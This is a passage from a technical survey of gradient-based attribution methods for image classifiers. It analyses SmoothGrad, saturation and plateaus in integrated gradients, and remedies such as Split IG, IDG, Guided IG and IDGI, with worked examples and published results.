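An ordinary gradient map always has a gap of zero because it involves no substitute. For other methods, the substitute is often implicit, so in practice the change in expected frequency is reported instead. For SmoothGrad, that change was 0.104 on the plain ReLU network and 0.005 on the softplus network.

The change in expected frequency is a poor measure of the gap. The rows $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$ have the same power spectrum and so the same expected frequency, but their nonzero entries fall on different pixels and their squared difference is 4.

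Even the exact gap can be misleading. In the sine-wave example, blurring with $\sigma=0.003$ changes the derivative by up to 9.9 but the score by less than 0.01, so the two functions would make the same prediction for nearly every image despite the large gap. The blurred derivative of about 2 better describes the effect of a visible change in brightness, while the original derivative is correct for an infinitesimal change, such as an attacker taking a tiny step.

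The objection is stronger when the noise is large. Suppose the score rises by 5 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0.495 to 0.505, and the score is flat everywhere else. At a brightness of 0.70, the derivative is zero and small changes have no effect. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.15$ gives about 5.5, because many of the noisy copies fall near or beyond the step. That number reflects the effect the pixel could have over a wide range of brightness, not its effect near 0.70.

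Large noise also produces inputs unlike the images the network was trained on. For a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every entry moves the input by a total distance of about 39. A white pixel is at the top of the valid range, so half of its noisy values fall above it. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*, link such out-of-range samples to extra noise that SmoothGrad introduces into its maps. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) lists two known weaknesses of SmoothGrad as out-of-distribution error and maps that change drastically with $\sigma$.

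Users can partly check whether the smoothed function differs from the original with almost no extra computation. SmoothGrad already passes every noisy copy through the network, and the mean of the resulting scores estimates $S_\sigma(x)$. If this mean is far from the original image's score, the map describes a substantially different function. A close match is less informative, because two functions can agree at one image and differ around it.

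Faster methods still change the function that the map explains. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), for example, avoids the computation and randomness of sampling by using a fixed formula to soften the on-off decisions inside the network. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) treats the problem as a trade-off between stability and fidelity, where a stable map is one that changes little when one training example is replaced. Training with smooth activations avoids the problem because the map is then the exact gradient of the network in use, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network.

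## Saturation at the input and along the path

Researchers use "saturation" for two effects. In the first, the output is flat at the input, so important features can have gradients near zero. This effect motivated integrated gradients (IG). In the second, the output stays level along a long stretch of an integration path while individual partial derivatives remain large. This effect can distort IG itself by adding large attributions of opposite sign to neighbouring pixels.

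### A flat output at the input

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, illustrate the missing gradient with a function of one feature:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although moving the feature from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. With baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and IG gives $2\times0.5=1$. This equals the change in output, as completeness requires. Walker and colleagues incorrectly give the attribution as 2.

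This kind of flatness is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues brightened thirty random ImageNet photographs from black to full intensity and recorded the output of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network. The class probability levelled off for every image, usually by about $\alpha=0.2$, even where the final probability was well below 1. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax function can't be the only cause. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned those features well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary.

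Saturation at the input can make existing speckle more visible, but it does not create speckle by itself. If two neighbouring pixels both feed a saturated unit, both derivatives are zero and the map is evenly black there. Existing speckle can become more visible because display software scales a map to its largest values. Suppose the pixels of an object have derivatives of 5 and the background pixels alternate between 0.05 and −0.05. The background is too faint to see. If the object's contribution saturates, its derivatives fall to 0 and the background becomes the brightest part of the map, although the background derivatives haven't changed.

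Sarpong and Commey distinguish saturation from shattered gradients, which fluctuate rapidly instead of vanishing. They also point out that IG with a single step is as vulnerable to saturation as the gradient map. More steps help only if the path leaves the flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes paths in language models that never leave it. For $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3)$ with baseline 0 and input 2.9, the gradient is zero all along the path and IG gives 0, yet raising the input by 0.2 would raise the output to 0.1. An attribution of 0 is correct for explaining the difference in output between baseline and input, since there is none, but it doesn't show a user what a small change to the input could do.

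### Large derivatives where the output is level

Write $d=x-x'$ for the difference between input and baseline, $v(\alpha)$ for the gradient at a point on the path, and $g(\alpha)$ for the output there. The gradient splits into a part along the path and a part at right angles to it:

$$v_\parallel=\frac{v\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d,\qquad v_\perp=v-v_\parallel$$

At each point on the path, pixel $i$ collects $d_i v_i$. Summed over all pixels, the two parts give

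$$\sum_i d_i\,v_{\parallel,i}=v\cdot d=g'(\alpha),\qquad \sum_i d_i\,v_{\perp,i}=0$$

The path-orthogonal gradient $v_\perp$ therefore adds nothing to the total change in output, but $d_i v_{\perp,i}$ is usually nonzero for a single pixel. When the output is flat along the path, $v\cdot d=0$, either because the gradient is zero, as in the example of $f$ above, or because it is large but orthogonal to the path.

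The function below shows what happens when it is large. Two neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ brighten together from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the score is

$$F=\min\!\Big(\frac{10a}{3},\;1+5(a-b)\Big)$$

Since $a=b=\alpha$ along the path, the output is $10\alpha/3$ until it reaches 1 at $\alpha=0.3$, and it stays at 1 from then on. The gradient is $(10/3,0)$ during the rise and $(5,-5)$ on the plateau, so

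$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{IG}_a&=0.3\times\tfrac{10}{3}+0.7\times5=4.5\\
\mathrm{IG}_b&=0.3\times0+0.7\times(-5)=-3.5
\end{aligned}$$

The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. The rise contributes $(1,0)$ and the plateau $(3.5,-3.5)$, although the output doesn't change on the plateau. In an image, the two pixels would appear as a strong positive value beside a strong negative one. Much of the plateau's contribution would cancel if the orthogonal gradient kept changing sign there, but Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points of a path tend to correlate.

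It would be a mistake to treat the whole orthogonal part as noise. Integrating both parts over the path gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\frac{d_i^2}{\|d\|^2}\big[F(x)-F(x')\big]+d_i\int_0^1 v_{\perp,i}\,d\alpha$$

The first term divides the total among pixels in proportion to the squared difference between the two images at each pixel, so the network affects this term only through the total. The second, orthogonal term contains all the information about which pixels the network uses. For the linear function $3x_1-2x_2+1$, whose correct attributions were $(6,-2)$, the first term gives $(3.2,0.8)$ and the second adds the remaining $(2.8,-2.8)$.

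### How much of an IG map comes from the plateau

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the plateau's contribution to Integrated Gradients (IG) by splitting the path in two. Their method, Split IG, finds the first point $\alpha^*$ at which the output has completed a chosen fraction $\psi$ of its total change. Left IG integrates from 0 to $\alpha^*$ and Right IG from $\alpha^*$ to 1, so the two maps add up to the ordinary IG map. By completeness, Left IG sums to $\psi$ times the total change in output and Right IG to the remaining $1-\psi$.

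With $\psi=0.9$, the left attributions therefore sum to nine times as much as the right ones, but the right map can still be larger. For the function $F$, the cut falls at $\alpha^*=0.27$, Left IG is $(0.9,0)$ and Right IG is $(3.6,-3.5)$. The Euclidean norm of the right map is 5.6 times that of the left.

Miglani and colleagues computed the same ratio for attributions of the labelled class's logit in three convolutional networks, using 2,500 ImageNet validation images, a baseline of zero and 200 steps. In the table, the ratio is the norm of Right IG divided by that of Left IG. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

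| Network | $\alpha^*$ at 90% | Ratio at 90% | Ratio at 95% | Ratio at 99% | Cosine at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 2.08 | 1.57 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

In Inception-v3, the logit completes 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path on average. The rest of the path contributes a map about two and a half times as large as the one from that first part. Gradients are largest during the rise, but the plateau is long and its gradients stay well above zero. The ratios are nearly the same whether map size is measured by the Euclidean norm or by the sum of absolute values.

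VGG-19 is the exception at the 99% threshold, where its left map is larger than its right map. Its logit rises more slowly and doesn't reach 99% until $\alpha=0.76$ on average, so Right IG covers only the last quarter of the path. The right map is still about three quarters the size of the left map.

Miglani and colleagues also found that the full IG map resembles Right IG (cosines of 0.85 to 0.88) more than Left IG (0.63 to 0.80). The sum of two vectors always points closer to the longer one, so this resemblance is not separate evidence. The low cosine between the left and right maps is new information, because it shows that the plateau doesn't just repeat the pattern of the rise.

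To compare quality, they set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once starting with each map's highest-ranked pixels and once with its lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. An area of zero means the ranking makes no difference. To compare stability, they estimated each map's max-sensitivity, relative to the map's size, from ten random perturbations of up to 0.05 per entry.

| Network | Area: Left, Right, full IG (higher is better) | Sensitivity: Left, Right, full IG (lower is better) |
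|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284, 0.157, 0.249 | 0.53, 0.67, 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171, 0.088, 0.146 | 0.77, 0.91, 0.81 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142, 0.081, 0.128 | 0.60, 0.90, 0.71 |

Dropping the plateau improved the area by 11% to 17% over full IG, a modest gain given how much of the map it removes. The test may also favour Left IG, because setting pixels to zero moves the image towards the baseline, where the left gradients come from. Miglani and colleagues judged Right IG to be noisier by eye but did not measure high-frequency content, and a large norm does not imply a speckled map.

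The cut at $\alpha^*$ marks only the first point where the logit crosses the threshold, so the right part of the path may not be flat. The logit can still overshoot its final value there and come back down. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the gradient's magnitude along the path before relying on an IG map, and to compare the map with Split IG if the output levels off early.

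### Logits or probabilities

The plateau's share also depends on whether the map is computed for a logit or a probability. For a probability, the class's own logit gradient is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is small where the prediction is confident and can reduce the plateau's contribution there.

Suppose $F$ is the logit of one class and the only other class has a logit of 0. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73 along the path, and the factor is 0.197 on the plateau. IG for the probability is then $(0.92,-0.69)$, most of which still comes from the plateau. If the logit is $10F$ instead, the probability reaches 0.99995, the factor drops to 0.000045, and IG is $(0.502,-0.002)$. When the prediction is very confident, explaining the probability therefore has almost the same effect as cutting the path.

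Miglani and colleagues warn that the softmax function can amplify saturated gradients as well as mute them. With 1,000 classes, a probability may start near 0.001, where the factor is about 0.001. If the probability then levels off at 0.5, the factor there is 0.25, so gradients on the plateau get 250 times as much weight as those at the start.

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but can change the logit gradients arbitrarily. If every logit gained a term $5(a-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are neighbouring pixels, each logit's gradient map would gain 5 at $a$ and −5 at $b$, with no effect on any prediction. Some of the speckle in a logit map could come from such a shared term, which would not affect a probability map.

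*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability, if it raises other logits more. Suppose two classes start with equal logits and a feature adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The first class's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the feature's attribution for that class is correctly positive in a logit map and negative in a probability map.

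Published recommendations conflict on whether to explain probabilities or logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that gradients of the probability best capture an input's impact on a class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested maps on networks with a trigger pattern planted at a known position, and found that gradient and integration methods located the trigger better when applied to logits. Using the difference between two logits avoids some of the drawbacks of both choices. Any term the logits share cancels, and the difference doesn't flatten merely because the probability is close to 1. However, it explains only the choice between those two classes.

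### Weighting the path by the change in output

If the plateau causes the noise, then reducing its weight should improve the map. Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), the method of Walker and colleagues, multiplies the gradient at each point by the slope of the output along the path:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\;g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

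A flat stretch has $g'(\alpha)=0$ and contributes nothing, so no threshold is needed. For the function $F$ above, IDG gives $0.3\times(10/3)^2\approx3.33$ to pixel $a$ and 0 to pixel $b$.

With this weighting, the attributions sum to the integral of $g'(\alpha)^2$, which is generally not the change in output. Walker and colleagues argue that IDG keeps completeness when the output never decreases, but for the function $3x$ between 0 and 1 the formula gives 9 instead of the required 3. The weight is also negative where the output falls along the path, so a pixel that lowers the output there receives a positive attribution.

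Walker and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images, five per class, with ResNet101, ResNet152 and ResNeXt. They used four insertion and deletion tests, a black baseline, and 50 steps for IG, Left IG and IDG. Left IG beat IG in all twelve combinations of test and network, and IDG beat both. On ResNet101, the insertion score rose from 0.498 for IG to 0.535 for Left IG and 0.592 for IDG, and the deletion score fell from 0.181 to 0.148 and 0.108. These results confirm, on other networks and with other tests, the ranking that Miglani and colleagues found.

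The IDG scores overstate the effect of the weighting, because IDG also concentrates its 50 steps where the output changes fastest. In one example, 31 of them fell between $\alpha=0$ and 0.2. A separate comparison on ResNet101 varied the weighting and the placement of steps independently:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
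| IG, concentrated steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG, even steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG, concentrated steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

The weighting alone accounts for a little under half of the full gain in insertion and somewhat over half of the gain in deletion. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't settle it, because the output in these images changes fastest near the black baseline. The weighting therefore favours dark images as well as steep stretches of the path, and gradients at dark images might be cleaner for some other reason.

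### Leading the path away from the plateau

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, change the path instead of the weights. They describe saturated regions, where the output is level, as places where the gradient does not point along the path. Their method picks a reference image from another class and uses gradient descent to change the input step by step, so that its activations in the network's next-to-last layer approach those of the reference. The images from these steps form the integration path, and the last one is the baseline.

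Each step moves mainly the pixels that separate the two classes in the network's representation, so the output drops quickly from the start. On ImageNet with Inception-v3, IG² raised the insertion score from IG's 0.476 to 0.656 and lowered the deletion score from 0.205 to 0.115. It also agreed better with object outlines drawn by people, scoring 0.805 against IG's 0.536, where 0.5 is chance.

As a test of the plateau hypothesis, this is ambiguous, because IG² replaces the baseline and the path together. Zhuo and Ge separated the two on images of faulty semiconductor wafers, where experts had marked the defects:

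| Path and baseline | Agreement with marked defects | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, black baseline | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight, IG² baseline | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| IG² path and baseline | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

The new baseline accounted for nearly all the gain in agreement with the experts and most of the gain on the deletion metric. The new path accounted for most of the gain on the insertion metric. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of saturation, since a baseline that the network assigns to another class may also shorten the plateau on a straight path.

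*EAP-GP* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, scoring the connections between internal components rather than pixels. It reports the same two effects, zero gradients at the input and straight paths that remain in saturated regions because their direction does not depend on the model. Its remedy is also a path that follows the model's gradients.

### Evidence from recent networks

Miglani and colleagues tested three networks dating from 2014 to 2015. No one appears to have measured the same left-to-right norm ratios on vision transformers, so the evidence for newer architectures is indirect.

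*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) tracks the output along the path for 100 ImageNet images with 200 steps. It finds a flat start, a region of rapid change and a plateau, so there is a level stretch at each end. Its method, ERIG, hands out the output's change at each step among the pixels, using weights $w_i$ that are never negative and sum to one:

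$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i=\int_0^1 w_i(\alpha)\,g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{v_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j^2/\tau}}$$

Where the output is nearly constant along the path, there is almost no change to attribute, so large derivatives of opposite sign can't accumulate there. With the recommended $\tau=3$, the attributions for $F$ are about $(0.98,0.02)$. If the output only rises along the path, no pixel can receive a negative attribution, even if it suppresses the score.

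ERIG beat IG on insertion and deletion for all six networks tested, including the transformers ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3. On ViT-Base, the insertion score rose from 0.535 with IG to 0.693 with ERIG. But ERIG's average lead over the strongest competing method on these fidelity tests was only 0.44%, and that competitor was usually IDGI, which also scales each step by the change in output. These results fit the plateau hypothesis, but both methods also replace the gradient with its square, which could explain part of the improvement over IG.

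The reported noise reduction is far larger, with an estimated noise variance on ResNet101 about ten orders of magnitude lower for ERIG than for IG. But this estimate depends on the scale of the map. Dividing every attribution by 1,000 would lower the variance by six orders of magnitude without changing the pattern. ERIG spreads its weights over about 150,000 inputs, so its attributions may already be very small.

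Cai and colleagues tested saliency maps by keeping only each map's top-ranked pixels, retraining the network's last layer on the reduced images and measuring accuracy. They then repeated the test with the top-ranked pixels removed. On ResNet50, methods with a baseline generally did better than those without. But on SwinT, a vision transformer, IG's rankings were nearly indistinguishable from random ones.

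They suggest two causes. A long plateau could dominate the average, which would explain why IG performed about as well as gradient times input, a method that uses only the gradient at the end of the path. Or interactions between features could cancel. Their example is $(x_1-x_2)^2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where IG gives zero to both features. But nothing cancels in this example, because both derivatives are zero along the whole path, as in the flat paths that *HETA* describes. Adding noise to the points on the path restored IG's performance on SwinT, which is compatible with either cause. Cai and colleagues did not test Split IG, which could have helped distinguish the two.

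### Does the plateau contain real evidence?

Completeness can't decide whether to keep the plateau. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, give the amount by which the attributions miss their required sum when a weight $w(\alpha)$ multiplies the gradients along the path:

$$R=\int_0^1\big(1-w(\alpha)\big)\,g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Where the output is exactly level, $g'(\alpha)=0$ and any weight will do. Both $(4.5,-3.5)$ and $(1,0)$ sum to 1 for the function $F$.

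Changing one pixel at a time shows that the larger numbers describe $F$ better. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1. Turning only pixel $b$ black raises it to 3.33, and turning only pixel $a$ black lowers it to −4. Pixel $b$ strongly suppresses the score and pixel $a$ strongly supports it, but their effects balance when both brighten together. Left IG with a 90% threshold gives $b$ an attribution of exactly zero. In this example, cutting off the plateau makes the map cleaner but less accurate because the plateau contains real evidence.

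A different function can have the same gradient on the plateau without the same effects:

$$G=\min\!\Big(\frac{10a}{3},1\Big)+0.005\sin\!\big(1000(a-b)\big)$$

Along the path the sine is zero, so the output is the same as before, but the sine's derivatives are 5 and −5 throughout. IG gives $(6,-5)$. Pixel $b$ can never change the output by more than 0.01, so its attribution of −5 is a badly misleading measure of its effect. Cutting the path at $\alpha=0.3$ reduces the attributions to $(2.5,-1.5)$ but does not remove the ripple, which is also present where the output rises. The two functions differ in how far the derivative of 5 extends away from the path, which cannot be determined from the output or gradients along it.

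The evidence from real images is mixed. Miglani and colleagues found that Right IG scored a little over half as well as Left IG in the pixel-removal test. A meaningless ranking would have scored about zero, so the right part of the path does contain information about the network. Some of that information may come from the last tenth of the output's rise, which the 90% threshold leaves in Right IG.

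Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that as the image brightens, a network first recognises strong, distinctive patterns and then fine-tunes its prediction with weaker ones. But their results for a photograph of a reflex camera suggest that gradients at high $\alpha$ can mislead. At low $\alpha$ the most important pixels lay on the camera. As $\alpha$ grew, the region above it gained importance, even though blacking out the areas above and to the left of the camera did not change the prediction.

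*Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah, 2025) recommends the opposite of Split IG, giving more weight to the end of the path near the input. It multiplies the gradients by $e^{\alpha}$, on the grounds that partly faded images are unrealistic and produce erratic gradients. Its saliency maps of brain scans highlight plausible regions, but the paper doesn't compare them numerically with IG.

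*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* uses the weight $\alpha$ and proves that it cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third. But the weight also shrinks the signal. When the gradient is constant, it halves the attribution, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the signal than in ordinary IG. With this weight, the rise in $F$ contributes only 0.15 to pixel $a$, while the plateau contributes 2.28 to $a$ and −2.28 to $b$.

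There is still good reason to distrust gradients near the start of the path. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that in language models, inputs at low $\alpha$ are far from anything the model saw in training, and their gradients are large enough to dominate IG. A dimmed photograph is still recognisable at $\alpha=0.2$, but Walker and colleagues single out one gradient at $\alpha=0.02$, where a white pixel has a brightness of only 5 out of 255, as an excellent explanation by itself.

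## Gradients that point away from the integration path

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that the path-orthogonal gradient's contributions to each pixel mostly do not cancel over the path, and that the remainder appears as noise in integrated-gradients (IG) maps. Later researchers proposed remedies that are hard to reconcile with one another.

### Why the contributions don't cancel

Averaging removes fluctuations only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose a pixel's orthogonal gradient fluctuates around zero with standard deviation $s$, and its values at any two of the $m$ steps have correlation $\rho$. The average over the path then has standard deviation

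$$s\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

With 200 steps, 7% of the fluctuation remains if there is no correlation, but 45% remains if the correlation is only 0.2. In the correlated case, more steps barely help because the remaining fraction cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.447$.

Gradients at different steps along the path should be somewhat correlated. For example, in a ReLU network without biases (the constants that each layer adds to its sums), scaling the input by any positive $\alpha$ scales the output by the same factor. Since $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$, the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. Every step on a path from a zero baseline then has the same gradient, so nothing can cancel. Real networks have biases, so units switch on and off as the image brightens. This changes the gradient, but the new gradient can still be related to the earlier one.

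### The evidence for each premise

The argument of Kapishnikov and colleagues rests on three premises:

- Gradients on the straight path are much longer than their component along the path.
- Gradients at different steps resemble one another, so their contributions add up.
- The pixels that collect these contributions are irrelevant to the prediction.

They report a difference in length of an order of magnitude and show the curves for one photograph. The model's output for that photograph hardly changes after $\alpha=0.3$, while the gradient stays large. It is plausible that gradients point mostly away from the path for many other images too, since a random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically has only 1/388 of its length along any given line.

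The evidence for resemblance also comes from one photograph, of a house finch, for which the gradients at $\alpha=0.1$, 0.5 and 0.9 were compared with those at all other steps. Miglani and colleagues' Left and Right IG maps are partly similar, which gives broader support, but only indirectly, because those maps contain the whole gradient and not just its orthogonal part.

As evidence that the affected pixels are irrelevant, Kapishnikov and colleagues offer a diagram of an invented output surface, with a very high and a very low score close to the same point of the path. The diagram illustrates how steep gradients can arise beside a path, but it can't show that the pixels are irrelevant in a real network.

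A function with no noise can have long gradients that are correlated between steps of the integration path. Suppose an image has 10,000 white pixels, and the score adds half of them and subtracts the other half. The gradient is the same at every step, with length 100 and no component along the straight path from a black baseline. IG gives each pixel $+1$ or $-1$, which is its exact contribution to the score.

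A further experiment avoids this objection. Kapishnikov and colleagues followed closed paths from an image through two random points and back, adding up the attributions along the way. Each closed path has a reverse with the opposite attributions, so the average over all such paths is zero for every pixel, and they counted any departure from zero as error. A linear function would produce no such error. Over 10,000 paths from 200 ImageNet images, the mean squared error of IG was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG, depending on the network. This is good evidence that straight-line attributions depend heavily on the route. Each result is exact for its own path, so whether to call that dependence an error is a matter of definition.

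### How Guided IG bends the path

Kapishnikov and colleagues would like a path $\gamma$ that minimises this noise objective:

$$\ell_{\text{noise}}=\sum_i\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right|d\alpha$$

The absolute value prevents cancellation, so a pixel that gains 5 and later loses 5 counts as 10. Finding the best path would require the network's gradients at every possible image. Guided IG therefore follows a greedy rule, which moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives first:

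1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that differ from the input image, pick the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move them towards their final values until the summed distance to the input has fallen by one step's share, such as 1/200 of the original distance. If they all arrive too soon, pick another 10% of the rest.
4. Add each pixel's movement times its derivative to its attribution.
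5. Compute the gradient at the new image and repeat until the image is complete.

Guided IG moves pixels with large derivatives later, since their derivatives may have shrunk by then. The images along the way therefore mix pixels that have reached their final values with pixels that haven't, and may look unlike anything in the training data. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues make the path pass through anchor points on the straight line. With $K$ anchors, Guided IG runs separately on $K+1$ segments. As $K$ grows, the result approaches ordinary IG.

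The main test measures agreement with human annotations. The score is the probability that a pixel inside the marked region has a higher saliency than one outside it, so a random map would score about 0.5. The saliency maps for the retina images come from a network that detects diabetic eye disease.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
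| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, Guided IG did worse on the retina images than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The same edge detector beat IG on Open Images, so a high score can't prove that a map explains the classifier. When Kapishnikov and colleagues combined IG and unanchored Guided IG with SmoothGrad, the gap between their scores on ImageNet with Inception shrank to 0.003 (0.773 for IG and 0.776 for Guided IG). They conclude that SmoothGrad and Guided IG probably reduce the same noise.

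Guided IG does less well on newer networks. In the ImageNet comparison in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, it did worse than IG on all six networks when the test removed top-ranked pixels, and its insertion score was higher than IG's on only two. It also took about 20 times as long per step, because each step depends on the one before, so the steps can't run in parallel.

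### IDGI and squared gradients

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, leave the path alone and change how each step hands out credit. Let $g$ be the gradient at a point $x_j$ on the path. The step from $x_j$ to $x_{j+1}$ has a part parallel to $g$ and a part perpendicular to it. To a first approximation only the parallel part changes the output, so Yang and colleagues call the other part the noise direction and discard it. They replace the step with a move along the gradient just long enough to produce the same change in output:

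$$\frac{g}{\|g\|^2}\,\big[F(x_{j+1})-F(x_j)\big]$$

Multiplying this move by the gradient, pixel by pixel, and adding up the steps gives

$$\mathrm{IDGI}_i=\sum_j\frac{g_i(x_j)^2}{\|g(x_j)\|^2}\,\big[F(x_{j+1})-F(x_j)\big]$$

The shares are non-negative and sum to one at every step, so the attributions add up to the change in output for any number of steps. A step where the output does not change contributes nothing.

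The discarded part contains useful information as well as noise. For $3x_1-2x_2+1$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, the correct attributions are $(6,-2)$. IDGI ignores how far each feature has moved and divides the rise of 4 in the ratio of the squared gradients, 9 to 4. This gives $(2.77,1.23)$, so the second feature receives positive credit even though it lowers the score. With input $(2,0)$, the second feature never changes, yet it receives 1.85 of the rise of 6.

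Yang and colleagues tested IDGI on eleven ImageNet classifiers, using 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified images for each. They applied it to the straight path, the Guided IG path and a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image. The insertion score rose in all 33 combinations of classifier and path. On InceptionV3 it rose from 0.348 to 0.478 for the straight path and from 0.368 to 0.460 for the guided path. With IDGI, the straight path scored higher than the guided path on all eleven classifiers, so using the guided path added no further benefit on this test.

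Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated much of this work on ten of the eleven networks, using mostly their own evaluation code. They confirmed the main result but found exceptions. IDGI slightly lowered the insertion score of the blurring path on MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ResNet101V2, by at most 0.007. On ResNet152V2 it lowered two other scores for the straight path. All four networks have skip connections, which Singhi and Kumari suspect may contribute to these drops. But IDGI raised the blurring path's insertion score on ResNet152V2 from 0.140 to 0.377, so skip connections can't fully explain them.

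The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. On InceptionV3, Singhi and Kumari measured an insertion score of 0.135 for IG, against 0.348 in the original study, while their IDGI score of 0.419 was much closer to the original study's score. They noticed that IDGI maps look patchier and don't trace the edges in the photograph. One likely reason is that IDGI omits IG's multiplication by the pixel difference, a step that can copy edges into a map.

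Guided IG has produced starkly different maps on a GPU and a CPU. Its greedy path could well be the cause, because a rounding difference can change which pixels fall into the lowest 10% by gradient magnitude, and that choice alters every later gradient.

### Both methods on a two-pixel example

For the function $F=\min\!\big(\tfrac{10a}{3},\,1+5(a-b)\big)$, IG gives $(4.5,-3.5)$ and IDGI gives $(1,0)$. The gradient is $(10/3,0)$ while the output rises from 0 to 1, so IDGI assigns the whole rise to pixel $a$. The output doesn't change on the plateau, so IDGI assigns nothing there.

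Guided IG starts at $(0,0)$ with the same gradient. Pixel $b$ has the smaller derivative, so it brightens first, at no cost. At $b=0.2$ the expression $1+5(a-b)$ has fallen to 0 and becomes the smaller of the two. From there to the end of the path the gradient is $(5,-5)$. The derivatives are now equal in size, so both pixels move. Pixel $a$ has its whole distance of 1 still to go and pixel $b$ has 0.8:

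$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{GIG}_a&=5\times1=5\\
\mathrm{GIG}_b&=0\times0.2+(-5)\times0.8=-4
\end{aligned}$$

The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, but the contrast between the two pixels is larger than with plain IG. Guided IG also does worse than the straight line on its own noise objective, with $5+4=9$ against $1+3.5+3.5=8$. Adding an anchor halfway along the line does not change these results.

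A much better path brightens $a$ first, which raises the output by 3.33. Brightening $b$ then has no effect until $b$ reaches 0.533, and lowers the output by 2.33 over the rest, for a noise objective of 5.67. The greedy rule misses this path because it compares derivatives only at the current image. Brightening $b$ adds nothing to the noise objective at first, but it leads into the region where both derivatives are large.

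Even the best path doesn't reproduce IDGI's $(1,0)$. The attributions $(5,-4)$ are the exact effects of switching on $b$ and then $a$, and $(3.33,-2.33)$ are the effects in the opposite order. Their average, the Shapley value, is $(4.17,-3.17)$. Kapishnikov and colleagues similarly define the true attribution as an average over all paths. Of the three methods, IG is the closest to the Shapley value and IDGI is by far the furthest from it, although IDGI's map is the cleanest.

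### Coarse content before fine

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that the straight path introduces fine texture at the same rate as large shapes. They expect this texture to cause erratic gradients early in the path, before the image contains a recognisable object, because networks are sensitive to fine detail.

Their method, Spectral IG, applies a singular value decomposition to the difference between input and baseline, one colour channel at a time. This writes the difference as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers:

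$$x-x'=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad \gamma(\alpha)=x'+\sum_i\phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

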